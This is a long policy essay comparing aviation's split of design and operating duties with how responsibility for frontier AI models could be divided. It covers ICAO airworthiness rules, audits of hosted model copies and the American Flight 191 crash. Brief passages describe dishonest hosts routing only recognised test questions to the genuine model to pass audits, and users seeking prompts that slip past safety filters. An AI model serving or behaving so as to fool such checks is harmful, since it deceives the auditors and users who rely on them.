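# Type certificate holders and continuing airworthiness: dividing design and operating duties in aviation and for frontier AI models

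## How aviation divides responsibility for a safe aircraft

A type certificate is a government document that defines the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller and certifies that the design meets the government's safety rules. The company that holds it, called the type certificate holder, remains responsible for the safety of the design for as long as aircraft of that type fly, though it usually owns few or none of them. The airlines that fly the aircraft, the approved workshops that repair them and the governments around the world that register them each have their own duties.

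Companies that train AI models are in a somewhat similar position because other firms run their models and build products on them, so writers on AI policy have begun to borrow from aviation. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches an approval scheme for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and takes its structure mainly from how the US regulator certifies aircraft types. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) draws on aviation's approvals for modified aircraft when it considers models that other companies have changed.

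### Certificates and parties

The shared vocabulary comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flight. Its airworthiness standard, *Annex 8 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022), uses *type design* to mean the data and information that define a type for the purpose of judging its airworthiness. In practice, these are drawings, specifications, reports and evidence that the design meets the rules. The type certificate applies to the design, so it covers every aircraft that anyone builds to that design.

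A *certificate of airworthiness* covers a single aircraft, identified by its serial number and registration marks. The country where the aircraft is registered issues the certificate, or accepts one from another country, based on evidence that this particular aircraft meets the design requirements. Under the standard form, the aircraft counts as airworthy only "when maintained and operated" as the rules and its operating limits require. For the certificate to stay valid, the country must also require periodic inspections or an approved equivalent system.

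An aircraft is *airworthy*, in ICAO's definition, when it conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. A mechanic may miss a corroded bracket on a soundly designed aircraft, or the bracket may have been too thin from the start, however well the airline maintains it. *Continuing airworthiness* is the set of processes that keep an aircraft meeting the requirements and safe to operate throughout its life, so it covers both problems. Aviation divides this work largely because the people who can spot a corroded bracket can rarely recalculate how thick it should have been.

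The type certificate holder is responsible for the design, and the manufacturer builds aircraft to that design. Often one company does both, but the rules allow them to be separate. A separate manufacturer must have a right of access to the approved design data. The operator, typically an airline, flies the aircraft and must keep it airworthy. A government-approved maintenance organisation inspects and repairs aircraft and signs the release that certifies the work. The governments involved include those of the State of Design, which is the country with jurisdiction over the type certificate holder, and the State of Registry, which is the country whose register lists the aircraft.

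An aircraft type normally has one State of Design and may have dozens of States of Registry. Jain (2026), in *FAA orders inspections of more than 470 Boeing 737 Max jets*, reports that about 2,300 Boeing 737 Max aircraft were in service in August 2026, 823 of them in the United States. Nearly two-thirds of the fleet was therefore outside the country that oversees its designer. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission observed in 2000 that the two states have "separate functions and duties, and two independent responsibilities". Leasing can involve a third country, because an airline may fly an aircraft registered abroad. Since 1997 the Convention has let the State of Registry transfer some of its functions to the airline's own state in such cases.

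All these standards bind governments, and a government that cannot comply with one must notify ICAO of the difference. National law applies them to companies. In the United States, *Continued Operational Safety*, a guidance page from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists reporting failures, malfunctions and defects among the holder's duties. The holder must also make its instructions for continued airworthiness, including later changes, available to every owner and to anyone else who must comply with them. Both duties also apply to the holder of a supplemental type certificate, the approval for a major change to an existing design.

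### Following one crack

Part II, Chapter 4 of Annex 8 sets out how countries share information about aircraft defects. In a hypothetical case, a company in Canada holds the type certificate for a 70-seat airliner. An airline in Kenya has one registered there and sends it to Portugal for a heavy inspection, where a mechanic finds a crack in a fitting that joins the wing to the fuselage.

Kenya, as the State of Registry, first decides whether the damage makes that one aircraft unairworthy. Portugal may keep the aircraft on the ground in the meantime, provided it tells Kenya immediately and passes on the details Kenya needs. If Kenya decides the aircraft is unairworthy, the aircraft stays on the ground until someone repairs it. Kenya may still allow a non-commercial flight, under limits it sets, to a place that can do the repair.

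The rest of Chapter 4 is about the other aircraft of the type. Kenya must ensure that a system exists to send information on faults, malfunctions and defects to the organisation responsible for the type design, here the Canadian company. This requirement covers aeroplanes over 5,700 kg and helicopters over 3,175 kg, and since 26 November 2026 it has also covered remotely piloted aeroplanes and helicopters. If the crack were in an engine part, the report would go to the engine's designer as well as the aircraft's. If another company had designed the fitting as a modification, that company would receive the report. Each country also decides what operators, maintenance organisations and type certificate holders must report to its own authority, so the holder should report the crack to the Canadian government within the deadlines that national law sets.

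At this point no other airline has to do anything. Canada, as State of Design, must have a system for receiving such reports, deciding whether and when to act, developing the action and sending it out. The holder, which has the design data, will do much of the engineering, but the government decides whether to make the action mandatory.

Suppose Canada decides that every airline must inspect the fitting within 500 flights. ICAO calls such a requirement mandatory continuing airworthiness information. It may require an inspection, a modification, a replacement part or a change to the operating limits, and governments commonly issue it as an airworthiness directive. Canada must send it to every country that has told Canada it has the type on its register, and to any other country that asks. A country that registers its first aircraft of a foreign type must notify the State of Design, in this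 case Canada. Without that notice, Canada would not know where to send the information.

Kenya then either adopts the Canadian requirement directly or assesses the information and takes the action it considers appropriate. Every other State of Registry has the same choice, so their decisions may well differ. A country that imposes a mandatory requirement of its own must send it to Canada, so that findings from one register can reach the others. The airline arranges the inspection, and a maintenance organisation signs for the work.

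Airlines need more from the designer than this channel guarantees. Brazil raised the point at the ICAO assembly in *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022). Operators and workshops also rely on the designer's manuals, service bulletins and other publications, which States of Registry often make compulsory. Annex 8 does not oblige the State of Design to supply those outside the mandatory information. According to Brazil, the designer provides these on commercial and contractual terms, which leaves their supply exposed to the laws and politics of several countries. National law can narrow this gap, as the US requirement to make maintenance instructions available does.

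The cycle of reports and instructions has recently run more than once for cracks in the wings of the Airbus A380. After cracks were reported in the middle spars of several aircraft (spars are beams that run along the inside of a wing), Airbus issued inspection instructions to operators on 4 November 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which does the State of Design's work for EU members, made inspections compulsory for all A380s the following month. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0280* (2025) required operators to send Airbus the result of each inspection within 30 days, even when they found nothing. Without the clean results, Airbus could not tell what share of the inspected fleet had cracked wings.

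A review of those results led to EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2026-0119-E* (2026) in June. It required a further inspection of 16 aircraft, five of them before they could carry passengers again. Operators had to get the instructions from Airbus and report back to it within seven days. Emirates flew 15 of the 16 and Qantas the other, according to the South China Morning Post's *Airbus to inspect 16 A380 planes after cracks found on wings* (2026). Prokerala's *EU orders urgent checks on 16 Emirates, Qantas A380s aircraft* (2026) reported that the Qantas aircraft was already in heavy maintenance in Dresden, so its inspection involved a French designer, an Australian airline and a German hangar. By November EASA had extended the urgent checks to more aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *More A380s Need Urgent Wing Spar Inspections, EASA Says*.

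### How the loop grew

ICAO built this procedure over decades. The first edition of Annex 8 dates from 1949, but ICAO's Council did not adopt rules on passing on continuing airworthiness information until April 1974. A provision on information about faults, malfunctions and defects followed in December 1982. In March 1994 the Council adopted a definition of the State of Design and a list of its responsibilities. For the twenty years before that, the Annex had rules for passing on the information but no defined State of Design with listed duties to act on it.

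The type certificate was not added to the Annex until an amendment of March 2001, although countries already used such certificates and ICAO's technical guidance already described them. ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014) arranges its guidance by the duties of the State of Registry, the State of the Operator, the State of Design and the State of Manufacture.

The list is still growing. A 2022 amendment dealt with states' responsibilities when a third party has modified or repaired an aircraft. Since 26 November 2026, the type certification of a remotely piloted aircraft has had to include the pilot's ground station and its data link to the aircraft, which extends the idea of a type design well beyond the airframe.

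### Weights, developers, hosts and deployers

A trained AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the accompanying software and enough computing power can run the model. The *frontier developer* is the company that trains it. A *host* runs it on its own or rented machines and sells access. A *deployer* uses it in a product or in its own work, as a bank might to answer customers' questions. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the weights and so the model's behaviour. A company other than the developer can do it.

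No single organisation controls this whole chain, and knowledge is scattered along it much as it is between an aircraft's designer and an airline. Developers know their models' limitations and past failures, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes, but not how other people will use them. Users know how they will use a model but may not know about failures that someone earlier in the chain has already identified.

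*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that each party take on the risk-management tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than the others have. The developer would do the testing that needs direct access to the model or its training data. Downstream companies would use the information they receive, ask for more where they need it, and report to the upstream provider. Airlines and type certificate holders exchange information in a similar way, but the profile is guidance to companies, whereas in aviation two governments have to make sure that reports and remedies are passed on.

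The EU's AI Act assigns legal duties by role. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists the three roles as providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", in the Act's words as quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Hosting is not one of the three roles, though a cloud company might fall under one of them because of its other activities. Yet *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) counts hosting services as a separate link in the chain, alongside model developers, adapters and application developers. It is hard to leave the host out of a comparison with aviation, because the host has the working copy of the model. *Regulating AI Agents* also warns that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end-users, which works badly when the people responsible lack practical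 control.

### Three ways to run a model

The developer may run the model itself. Customers then send requests through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and never hold the weights. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes this restricted access as typical of proprietary models. The arrangement has no close counterpart among airliners, because the developer designs and manufactures the model and also does much of the operator's job, as if an aircraft maker kept every aircraft it built and sold seats. The developer can monitor the model's behavior as far as its privacy terms allow, and it can correct or withdraw the model for all customers from its own machines. However, it may learn what a deployer did with an answer, and whether anyone was harmed, only if somebody reports it.

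In a second arrangement, a cloud company hosts the model under an agreement with the developer and sells access to its own customers. This is the closest parallel to the relationship between a type certificate holder and an airline. The developer knows who its hosts are and could keep a list of them. Their agreement determines whether the developer sees the requests, hears about faults or can insist that a host install a corrected version. A user can also host the model itself, on a self-contained machine on its own premises, as *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) points out. A ministry or a bank that ran a licensed model this way might let the developer see very little.

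A developer may instead publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and fine-tune them and pass the result on. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that open models of this kind support broad collaboration but may lack long-term support. The developer has no full list of who is running the model. Canada could write to Kenya about the cracked fitting because Kenya had given notice of its first aircraft, but people who copy weights give no such notice. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Altered copies also create a dispute over whose design they are. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* explains that the AI Act partly resolves this, because a deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider in law.

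A type certificate holder must keep the design data, collect defect reports from aircraft that belong to other people, work out what is wrong and how urgent it is, and supply a remedy to everyone who flies the type, for as long as anyone does. A frontier AI developer might run a model itself, have a cloud company host it, or release weights that end up on thousands of other people's machines. It can use more than one of these arrangements for the same model, and would then have quite different powers over identical copies. This raises the question of whether it could hold a type certificate holder's duty under all three.

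## What counts as the approved design, and checking each copy against it

A type certificate holder can take responsibility for aircraft it has never seen because the certificate fixes the design and someone checks every aircraft against it before it enters service. A developer taking on the same duty for a model would need both a fixed design and a way to check copies against it, but AI has no agreed version of either.

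### How certification fixes a design

A design's *certification basis* is the set of rules it has to meet. ICAO publishes broad standards and leaves the detail to national airworthiness codes, so the basis is normally one of those codes as it stood at a certain date. It stays with the type for decades. A country that later approves a modification or repair judges it against the requirements behind the original certificate, unless the country decides newer ones should apply.

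The people who write these codes have existing aircraft in mind, and a new design may have features they never considered. If a feature makes a rule inappropriate, the certifying country must substitute a suitable one that is at least as safe. If the rules are inadequate, it must add to them. American and European regulators call these additions *special conditions*. The A380, with its two full-length passenger decks, had 32. A country must also withhold approval from a design with known or suspected dangerous features that the rules do not guard against, even if it meets every written rule.

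The applicant uses documents, and whatever inspections, ground tests and flight tests the government thinks necessary, to prove that the design complies. The proof is limited to the *anticipated operating conditions*, in which no feature of the design may make it unsafe. These are the conditions that experience has shown or that one can reasonably foresee during the aircraft's working life, given its intended operations. They include the weather, the terrain, the state of the aircraft and the efficiency of the people who work with it. ICAO leaves out extremes that operating procedures can effectively avoid. For instance, a designer need not make an engine that runs indefinitely in volcanic ash if airlines can route flights around the cloud. ICAO also leaves out extremes so rare that designing for them would demand more safety than experience has shown to be necessary and practical.

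The crew learns these limits from the flight manual. Every aircraft must come with a manual, placards or other documents that state the limits within which it counts as airworthy, such as maximum speeds and weights. The designer is responsible for the aircraft within those limits, and the airline must operate it within them.

Approving a design does not protect a passenger whose aircraft differs from it. The country with authority over the final assembler must therefore ensure that each aircraft is airworthy when it leaves the factory, which includes conforming to the approved design. It does this largely by approving the factory. Inspectors examine the production data, premises and processes, and confirm that the manufacturer's quality system can guarantee that every aircraft meets this standard, including parts from suppliers. Records must trace each part to its origin and to the approved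 data for it.

The checks on a remotely piloted aircraft also cover its control station and data link, which are now part of its certification. The aircraft's certificate of airworthiness must show that the complete system conforms to the type design and is safe to operate, and the standard form has spaces for the permitted types of station and link. If the station or link is defective, the aircraft may not fly until someone fixes the defect, even if the airframe is sound. Because an outside communications company may own the link, ICAO has defined two statements, one of the service quality the operator requires from that company and one of the quality the company delivers.

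### What a model's type design would contain

The narrowest definition of the approved design is the file of weights. Copies of the file can match bit for bit, which is an advantage over airframes, since even two wings built to the same drawing differ slightly. A host can confirm the match by computing a short digital fingerprint of its copy and comparing it with the developer's.

However, weights do nothing until software runs them, and several other choices affect what comes out.

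| Part of the running system | What it does | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | The developer, until someone else has a copy they can alter |
| Numerical precision | How finely the machine represents each number. Rounding to fewer bits, called *quantization*, saves memory and money | Whoever runs the model |
| Serving software and hardware | Arranges the conversation in the form the model expects and computes the answer | Whoever runs the model, often with open-source software that a third party maintains |
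| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the user's messages | The deployer, or the developer in its own products |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that block certain requests or answers | Whoever runs the model. Deployers may add their own, and someone running published weights may have none |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness goes into the choice of each next word | The deployer or user, within whatever range the host allows |
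| Connected tools | Search engines, databases and other programs that the model can operate | The deployer and the tools' suppliers |

A developer that runs its own model controls the items in the upper half of this table and usually the filters. It seldom controls all the prompts and tools, because customers bring their own. Once the weights are public, the developer can do little more than give advice on any item in the table.

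The law has mostly taken the narrow view. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that rules based on computing power, such as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, apply to a model's training and treat the finished model as the thing to regulate. Ansari objects that capability increasingly comes from choices made after training. A host can run a model many times on one problem or let it reason for longer, sometimes at a cost comparable to that of a small training run. A deployer can connect it to tools and a lasting memory. Compression can let it run on consumer hardware, where no large company oversees its use.

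The remotely piloted aircraft suggests a broader definition that would still be manageable. The developer could specify the weights together with approved precisions, serving software and filters, and set ranges for the choices that others make. A host that used an unlisted precision would then have a nonconforming copy, and a deployer that set the randomness too high would be outside the limits, like a pilot who flies too fast. Any certification scheme based on aviation's, including the one in *Certified Safe*, would need a definition like this. How much it has to include depends on how much the items in the lower rows of the table change a model's behaviour in practice.

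### Differences between copies of one model

Many companies sell access to Meta's Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 of these services, as they stood in the summer of 2024, with the published weights. The services came from nine companies and covered four Llama models.

The researchers could see only the text that came out. A model's answers vary at random, so a difference between two single answers would prove nothing, and they compared samples instead. They gave each service 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue, collected an average of ten continuations per fragment, and did the same with reference copies of the weights. They then counted the positions at which two continuations of the same fragment had the same character. Let *A* be the average count for two continuations from the reference copy, *B*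 the average for two from the service, and *C* the average for one of each. Apart from a scaling factor, the distance between the two models is:

*A* + *B* − 2*C*

If the service runs the same model in the same way, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose two continuations from the reference copy agree at 12 positions on average, two from the service also agree at 12, but one from each agree at only 10. The distance is then 4. Whether 4 is too large to be chance depends on how large the distance typically is between two samples from the reference copy. Statisticians call this kind of distance a maximum mean discrepancy.

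In trials on models that the researchers had altered themselves, by quantizing them or adding a hidden statistical watermark to their output, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the change. It was less likely to detect a change when it compared characters than when it compared the word fragments that models produce, and with commercial services it had to compare characters. The audit may therefore have missed some changes.

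It still flagged 11 of the 31 services. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one would be expected by chance. Perplexity's services failed every test and Amazon's failed several, while Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed them all. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that would alter the output. One was Together, which the paper states Liang co-founded.

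A failed test showed that a service was different, but not that it was worse or less safe. On programming problems, which a computer can mark, larger distances were only loosely correlated with larger gaps in accuracy (R² = 0.39). Gao and colleagues also had to choose their own tolerance, and they treated a service as faithful if it matched either the full-precision weights or a common 16-bit version. An official type design would have to set the tolerance in advance, because a host that rounds the weights to 8 bits may sincerely regard the result as the same model.

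These services have had more than two years to change, but researchers still use the method. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. OpenAI does not publish the weights of the models concerned, so the paper used the official service as the reference. One seller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official versions on sets of mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, a pass would not certify a seller as faithful, since the test covers only the answers in the sample.

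A dishonest host could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cryptographic proofs that a host ran the right model would deal with this, but they need the host's cooperation and a great deal of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and judged that fifteen already had a commercial technical basis. That readiness assumes that the party serving the model cooperates, and none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state serving the model.

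Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes its weights and has tried to check the hosts itself. Moonshot's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) announced an addition to a public tool that the company had built because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for one version of the tool, that version sends Moonshot's test conversations to a host, records why each answer ended and which tools the model tried to use, and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service.

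When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, it explained some of the odd scores that users had reported. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many came from the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by enforcing the right settings on its own service. It then tested a range of hosts and found subtler differences that were widespread. Its newer set of six checks first confirms that a host enforces the settings, then tests how the host handles images, long answers, tool use and programming. The set includes long mathematical answers because they expose damage from quantization that does not show in short ones. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

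Moonshot AI also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can test their systems before customers arrive, and it plans a public ranking of the results. This is fairly close to a conformity programme, but joining is voluntary, and Moonshot competes for customers with the hosts it would rank.

Sometimes the fault is in the files the developer released, not in the host's setup. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. It advises readers to use copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. A chat template is a small file, distributed with the weights, that arranges messages and tool descriptions into the text the model reads. Two hosts with identical weights could get different results because one downloaded the model before the template was corrected.

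Similar differences arise when the developer has far more control. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced complaints about its Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure faults. The first sent requests to servers configured for a different length of text. In the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The share varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The second fault, a misconfiguration of some servers, corrupted the output of three models. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

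Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip and says it has "strict equivalence standards" for them. These are conformity rules, but the company writes them and checks its own compliance. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of incident notices, Anthropic dates one fault from 5 August to 4 September and thanks users for reports that helped isolate the problems. It later promised more sensitive evaluations.

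In March and April 2026 Anthropic had trouble of a different kind, with its programming assistant Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. From 26 March to 10 April a bug also repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed the bug. The report found nothing wrong with the API or the systems that run the models.

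On 16 April Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. It had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, and two models scored 3% lower on one of them. The company removed the line on 20 April and now runs a wide range of evaluations on every change to the prompt.

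If the type design consisted only of the weights, none of these changes would have been a design change, yet users noticed that the assistant had become worse. A deployer can also rewrite its own product's system prompt in an afternoon, and the developer may never hear of it. These are good reasons to include at least some limits on prompts and settings in the approved design, even though the developer could not enforce those limits everywhere.

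### Safe under which conditions?

Identical copies would solve only part of the problem, because a certificate also has to specify the conditions in which the design is safe. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, borrows a term from automated driving, the *operational design domain*, for the specific conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. For example, a car that can safely drive itself on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. General-purpose models have no such defined conditions, and Khlaaf concludes that the number of possible applications makes evaluating their safety "intractable". Khlaaf also points out that aviation regulators approve a particular design under specific requirements and have no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles.

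Trail of Bits (2023), the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, went further, telling a US government consultation that there can be no AI accountability or regulation without a defined context. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) applies the argument to military systems, using the old engineering distinction between verification and validation. *Verification* shows that a system meets its safety specifications, while *validation* shows that it does its job in its real setting without unacceptable risk. A high score on a general benchmark provides neither for a weapons system, because nobody has specified what the system must do or where.

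Khlaaf's remedy is a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The assessors would consider who uses the system and whom it affects, which parts could fail or be attacked, and what is at stake. They would then rank each hazard by multiplying its severity by its probability. A bank could seek approval for a model that drafts letters for a clerk to check, and a hospital would need separate approval for summarising patients' notes. Like a flight manual, the approval would set limits on use, and a deployer that exceeded them would be responsible. The weak point is the probability. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating how often an AI system will fail is an open problem, because a model's designer determines how it learns but not what it learns.

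Another reply is to limit what the model's output can do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) considers models that help control physical machinery. It argues that their use can be trustworthy without full verification of the unrestricted model, as long as independent evidence and operating constraints govern how outputs reach the machine. An engineer could then certify the barrier between the model and the machine without being able to certify the model itself. Much of the responsibility would move to whoever builds that barrier, who will often not be the model's developer.

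Both replies work better for a model used in a bank or a factory than for a public chatbot, which people use for almost anything. They are also weaker against deliberate misuse. ICAO can leave very rare conditions out of a design's requirements because weather hits a wing's weak point only by chance, but some users deliberately search for the rare prompt that gets past a safety filter. A user who wants help with a weapon will also ignore the list of approved uses. The developer would need limits against such misuse that apply whatever the deployer's stated purpose.

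An aircraft engine is a closer parallel to a model that goes into many products. An engine can have its own type certificate. Its designer declares its ratings, conditions and limitations, and the aircraft's designer has to show that the aircraft is safe with that engine installed. A frontier developer could certify a model in the same way and leave the deployer to show that the finished product is safe. But an engine maker can declare a maximum thrust and temperature and test the engine at both, and nobody has yet agreed what the equivalent ratings would be for a model.

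## What operators and maintenance organisations must do

An airline has to fly within the designer's limits and keep every aircraft in the condition the designer assumed when setting those limits. Most of the law on operators concerns the second duty.

### Who is responsible for the aircraft

In the United States, federal regulations make the owner or operator of an aircraft primarily responsible for keeping it airworthy, which includes complying with airworthiness directives (*§ 91.403 General*, eCFR). The rule applies to a weekend pilot with a two-seater as well as to an airline.

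Airlines must also follow a longer set of rules, the eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*. An airline may hire another company for any of this work, but it stays primarily responsible. In 2015 the FAA specified that an airline must be directly in charge of all regularly scheduled maintenance its contractors do, and of any essential work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. The airline's representative need not watch the mechanics constantly but must be available when they need a decision. The contractor works from the airline's manual. Every month the airline gives the FAA an up-to-date list of its contractors, with the place and type of work for each.

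The manual must also list the jobs that need a separate inspection. Nobody may inspect their own work. Only an inspector's own superiors, or a manager in charge of both inspection and maintenance, may overrule a finding, so a maintenance supervisor whose aircraft is late cannot approve the work despite the finding.

Under section 121.373 of these rules, the airline must continually analyse whether its inspection and maintenance programmes work, and correct them if they do not, even where a contractor carries them out. If the FAA finds a programme inadequate, it can order changes. The airline then has 30 days to ask the FAA to reconsider, and its request suspends the order except in an emergency.

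This self-monitoring includes numerical limits for twin-engined aircraft on routes far from any airport. The airline must calculate the average rate of in-flight shutdowns for each engine type over 12 months. The limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours if the approved route is never more than 120 minutes from an airport, and 0.02 on the most remote routes. An airline with 40 such aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, logs 320,000 engine hours a year. It would exceed the first limit with its 17th shutdown in a year and the second with its seventh. It would then have to review its operations for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days.

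European law assigns maintenance planning and physical work to separately approved organisations, though one company may hold both approvals. Part-M of the EU's continuing airworthiness regulation makes the airline responsible for its aircraft. The airline normally needs approval under Part-CAMO as a *continuing airworthiness management organisation* (CAMO). The CAMO writes the maintenance programme, tracks airworthiness directives and decides what work each aircraft needs and when. A workshop approved under Part-145 does the work and signs the certificate that releases the aircraft to service. The CAMO is usually at fault if nobody ordered an inspection, and the workshop is usually at fault if a mechanic did it badly.

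### From the designer's instructions to the airline's programme

The designer has to supply *instructions for continued airworthiness*, which set out the inspections, intervals and procedures that keep the type safe. An airline has to adapt them into a schedule for its own fleet, hangars and routes.

*Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how airlines did this for the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a three-engined airliner of the 1970s. A working group of airlines and the manufacturer drafted the guidelines with FAA observers present. An FAA review board then issued a minimum programme. Each airline wrote its own version, and its local FAA inspector checked that version against the minimum.

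The group had three ways of maintaining a part. Mechanics replaced or overhauled parts that wear predictably, such as engine components, after a fixed time. They monitored the output of other parts for signs of decline. They inspected most of the structure at intervals against a physical standard. The designer ranked the important structural parts by their resistance to fatigue, corrosion and crack growth. Airlines inspected the weakest on every aircraft every 4,000 flying hours, and the strongest on only a twelfth of the fleet every 20,000 hours.

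Parts of the bulkhead at the back of each *pylon*, the structure that holds an engine under the wing, fell into both groups. Airlines inspected the upper lug on every aircraft because it carried high stresses, but inspected the flange on only a sample of aircraft because its stresses were low. This was sensible for fatigue and corrosion, but it did not allow for someone damaging the flange with a tool. The NTSB noted that such programmes were not designed to find damage from bad manufacturing or maintenance.

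An airline may change some of the designer's maintenance instructions, but it may not change the *airworthiness limitations* section on its own authority. This section contains mandatory replacement times and inspection intervals, and under section 91.403(c) nobody may operate the aircraft without complying with these or with approved alternatives. The airline has more freedom with the other instructions, because US rules measure its work against its own manual. In the 1970s airlines often wrote their own step-by-step procedures when their engineers thought they had found a quicker way, and they didn't need approval. A European Part-145 workshop has less freedom, since it may alter a maintenance instruction only if it can show that the result is at least as good, and it must inform the type certificate holder.

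### American Airlines Flight 191

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 was taking off from Chicago when its left engine and pylon tore away from the wing. The aircraft flew for 31 seconds, rolled to the left and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground.

McDonnell Douglas had issued two service bulletins calling for new bearings where the pylons join the wings. It told operators to remove the engine first and then the pylon. American wanted to do the job during scheduled maintenance, when the engines would otherwise have stayed on. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, a later account of the accident, puts the time for an engine change on this aircraft at about 24 hours, compared with four on the smaller DC-9. American expected to save about 200 working hours per aircraft by lowering the engine and pylon together on a forklift. Mechanics would also have to undo only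 27 pipes, cables and other connections instead of 79.

American's staff discussed the idea with McDonnell Douglas's local representative, who testified to telling them that the company would not encourage it because of the risk in fitting the combined unit back onto the wing. American's manager remembered some concern about clearances. McDonnell Douglas had no authority to approve or forbid a customer's procedure. In April 1977, at American's request, it supplied the combined unit's centre of gravity.

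A little arithmetic shows why the order of work mattered. If the front of the pylon stays attached while its support drops, the front fitting acts as a pivot and the rear end swings up against the wing. The force at the rear is roughly

weight × distance from the pivot to the centre of gravity ÷ distance from the pivot to the rear bulkhead.

The pylon alone weighed 1,865 pounds. Its centre of gravity was 3 feet ahead of the pivot and the rear bulkhead was about 6 feet behind the pivot, so the pylon's weight could exert a force of about 930 pounds at the bulkhead. With the engine attached, the weight was 13,477 pounds and the centre of gravity was 9 feet ahead, which raised the force to about 20,200 pounds. In tests the flange broke at less than 8,000 pounds. A clumsy mechanic following the manufacturer's sequence would probably have done no harm, but American's procedure relied on the forklift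 driver never letting the load slip.

On 29 and 30 March 1979 mechanics in Tulsa did the work on the aircraft that later crashed. They found American's written sequence difficult and undid the rear fitting before the front one, which made the front fitting a pivot. At some point the forklift ran out of fuel, and in later tests its forks could sink an inch in half an hour without power. The flange cracked along about 10 inches, but the NTSB could not establish which movement did the damage. The crack grew to about 13 inches over the next eight weeks and 341 flying hours before the flange failed.

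A DC-10 can fly with one engine gone, but the departing pylon cut hydraulic lines in the left wing. That wing's outer slats, panels that extend from the front of the wing to give lift at low speed, then retracted. The wing would now stall at 159 knots, and the loss of electrical power had disabled the stall warning. The crew followed the airline's engine-failure procedure, slowed from 172 knots to 159, and lost control. Every pilot who repeated their inputs in a simulator also lost control.

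American failed in most of its operating duties. Its engineers did not check whether a forklift was precise enough for the job. Its mechanics did not formally tell the engineers that the sequence was hard to follow or that they had changed it. The work order did not require an inspection of the pylon structure afterwards. Continental Airlines had devised a similar method and cracked the same flange on two aircraft, in December 1978 and February 1979. It blamed both cases on mechanics' errors and kept using the method, and no rule required it to tell the FAA.

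The FAA was no better informed about American. Its Tulsa office had asked the airline to send only the cover sheets of its engineering orders. The inspector responsible for American's maintenance there learned about the forklift on 30 May, five days after the crash.

As the designer, McDonnell Douglas should have foreseen that airlines would remove pylons. It left only 0.08 inches between the bolt heads on the flange and the wing fitting, and the NTSB judged the attachment unnecessarily vulnerable to damage during maintenance. The stall warning had a single motor to shake the pilot's control column, with a second as an optional extra. McDonnell Douglas had also never analysed what would happen to the other systems if an engine and pylon came off, because it treated this like losing a wing, even though an aircraft can keep flying without an engine. All of this met the rules in force when the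 FAA certified the design.

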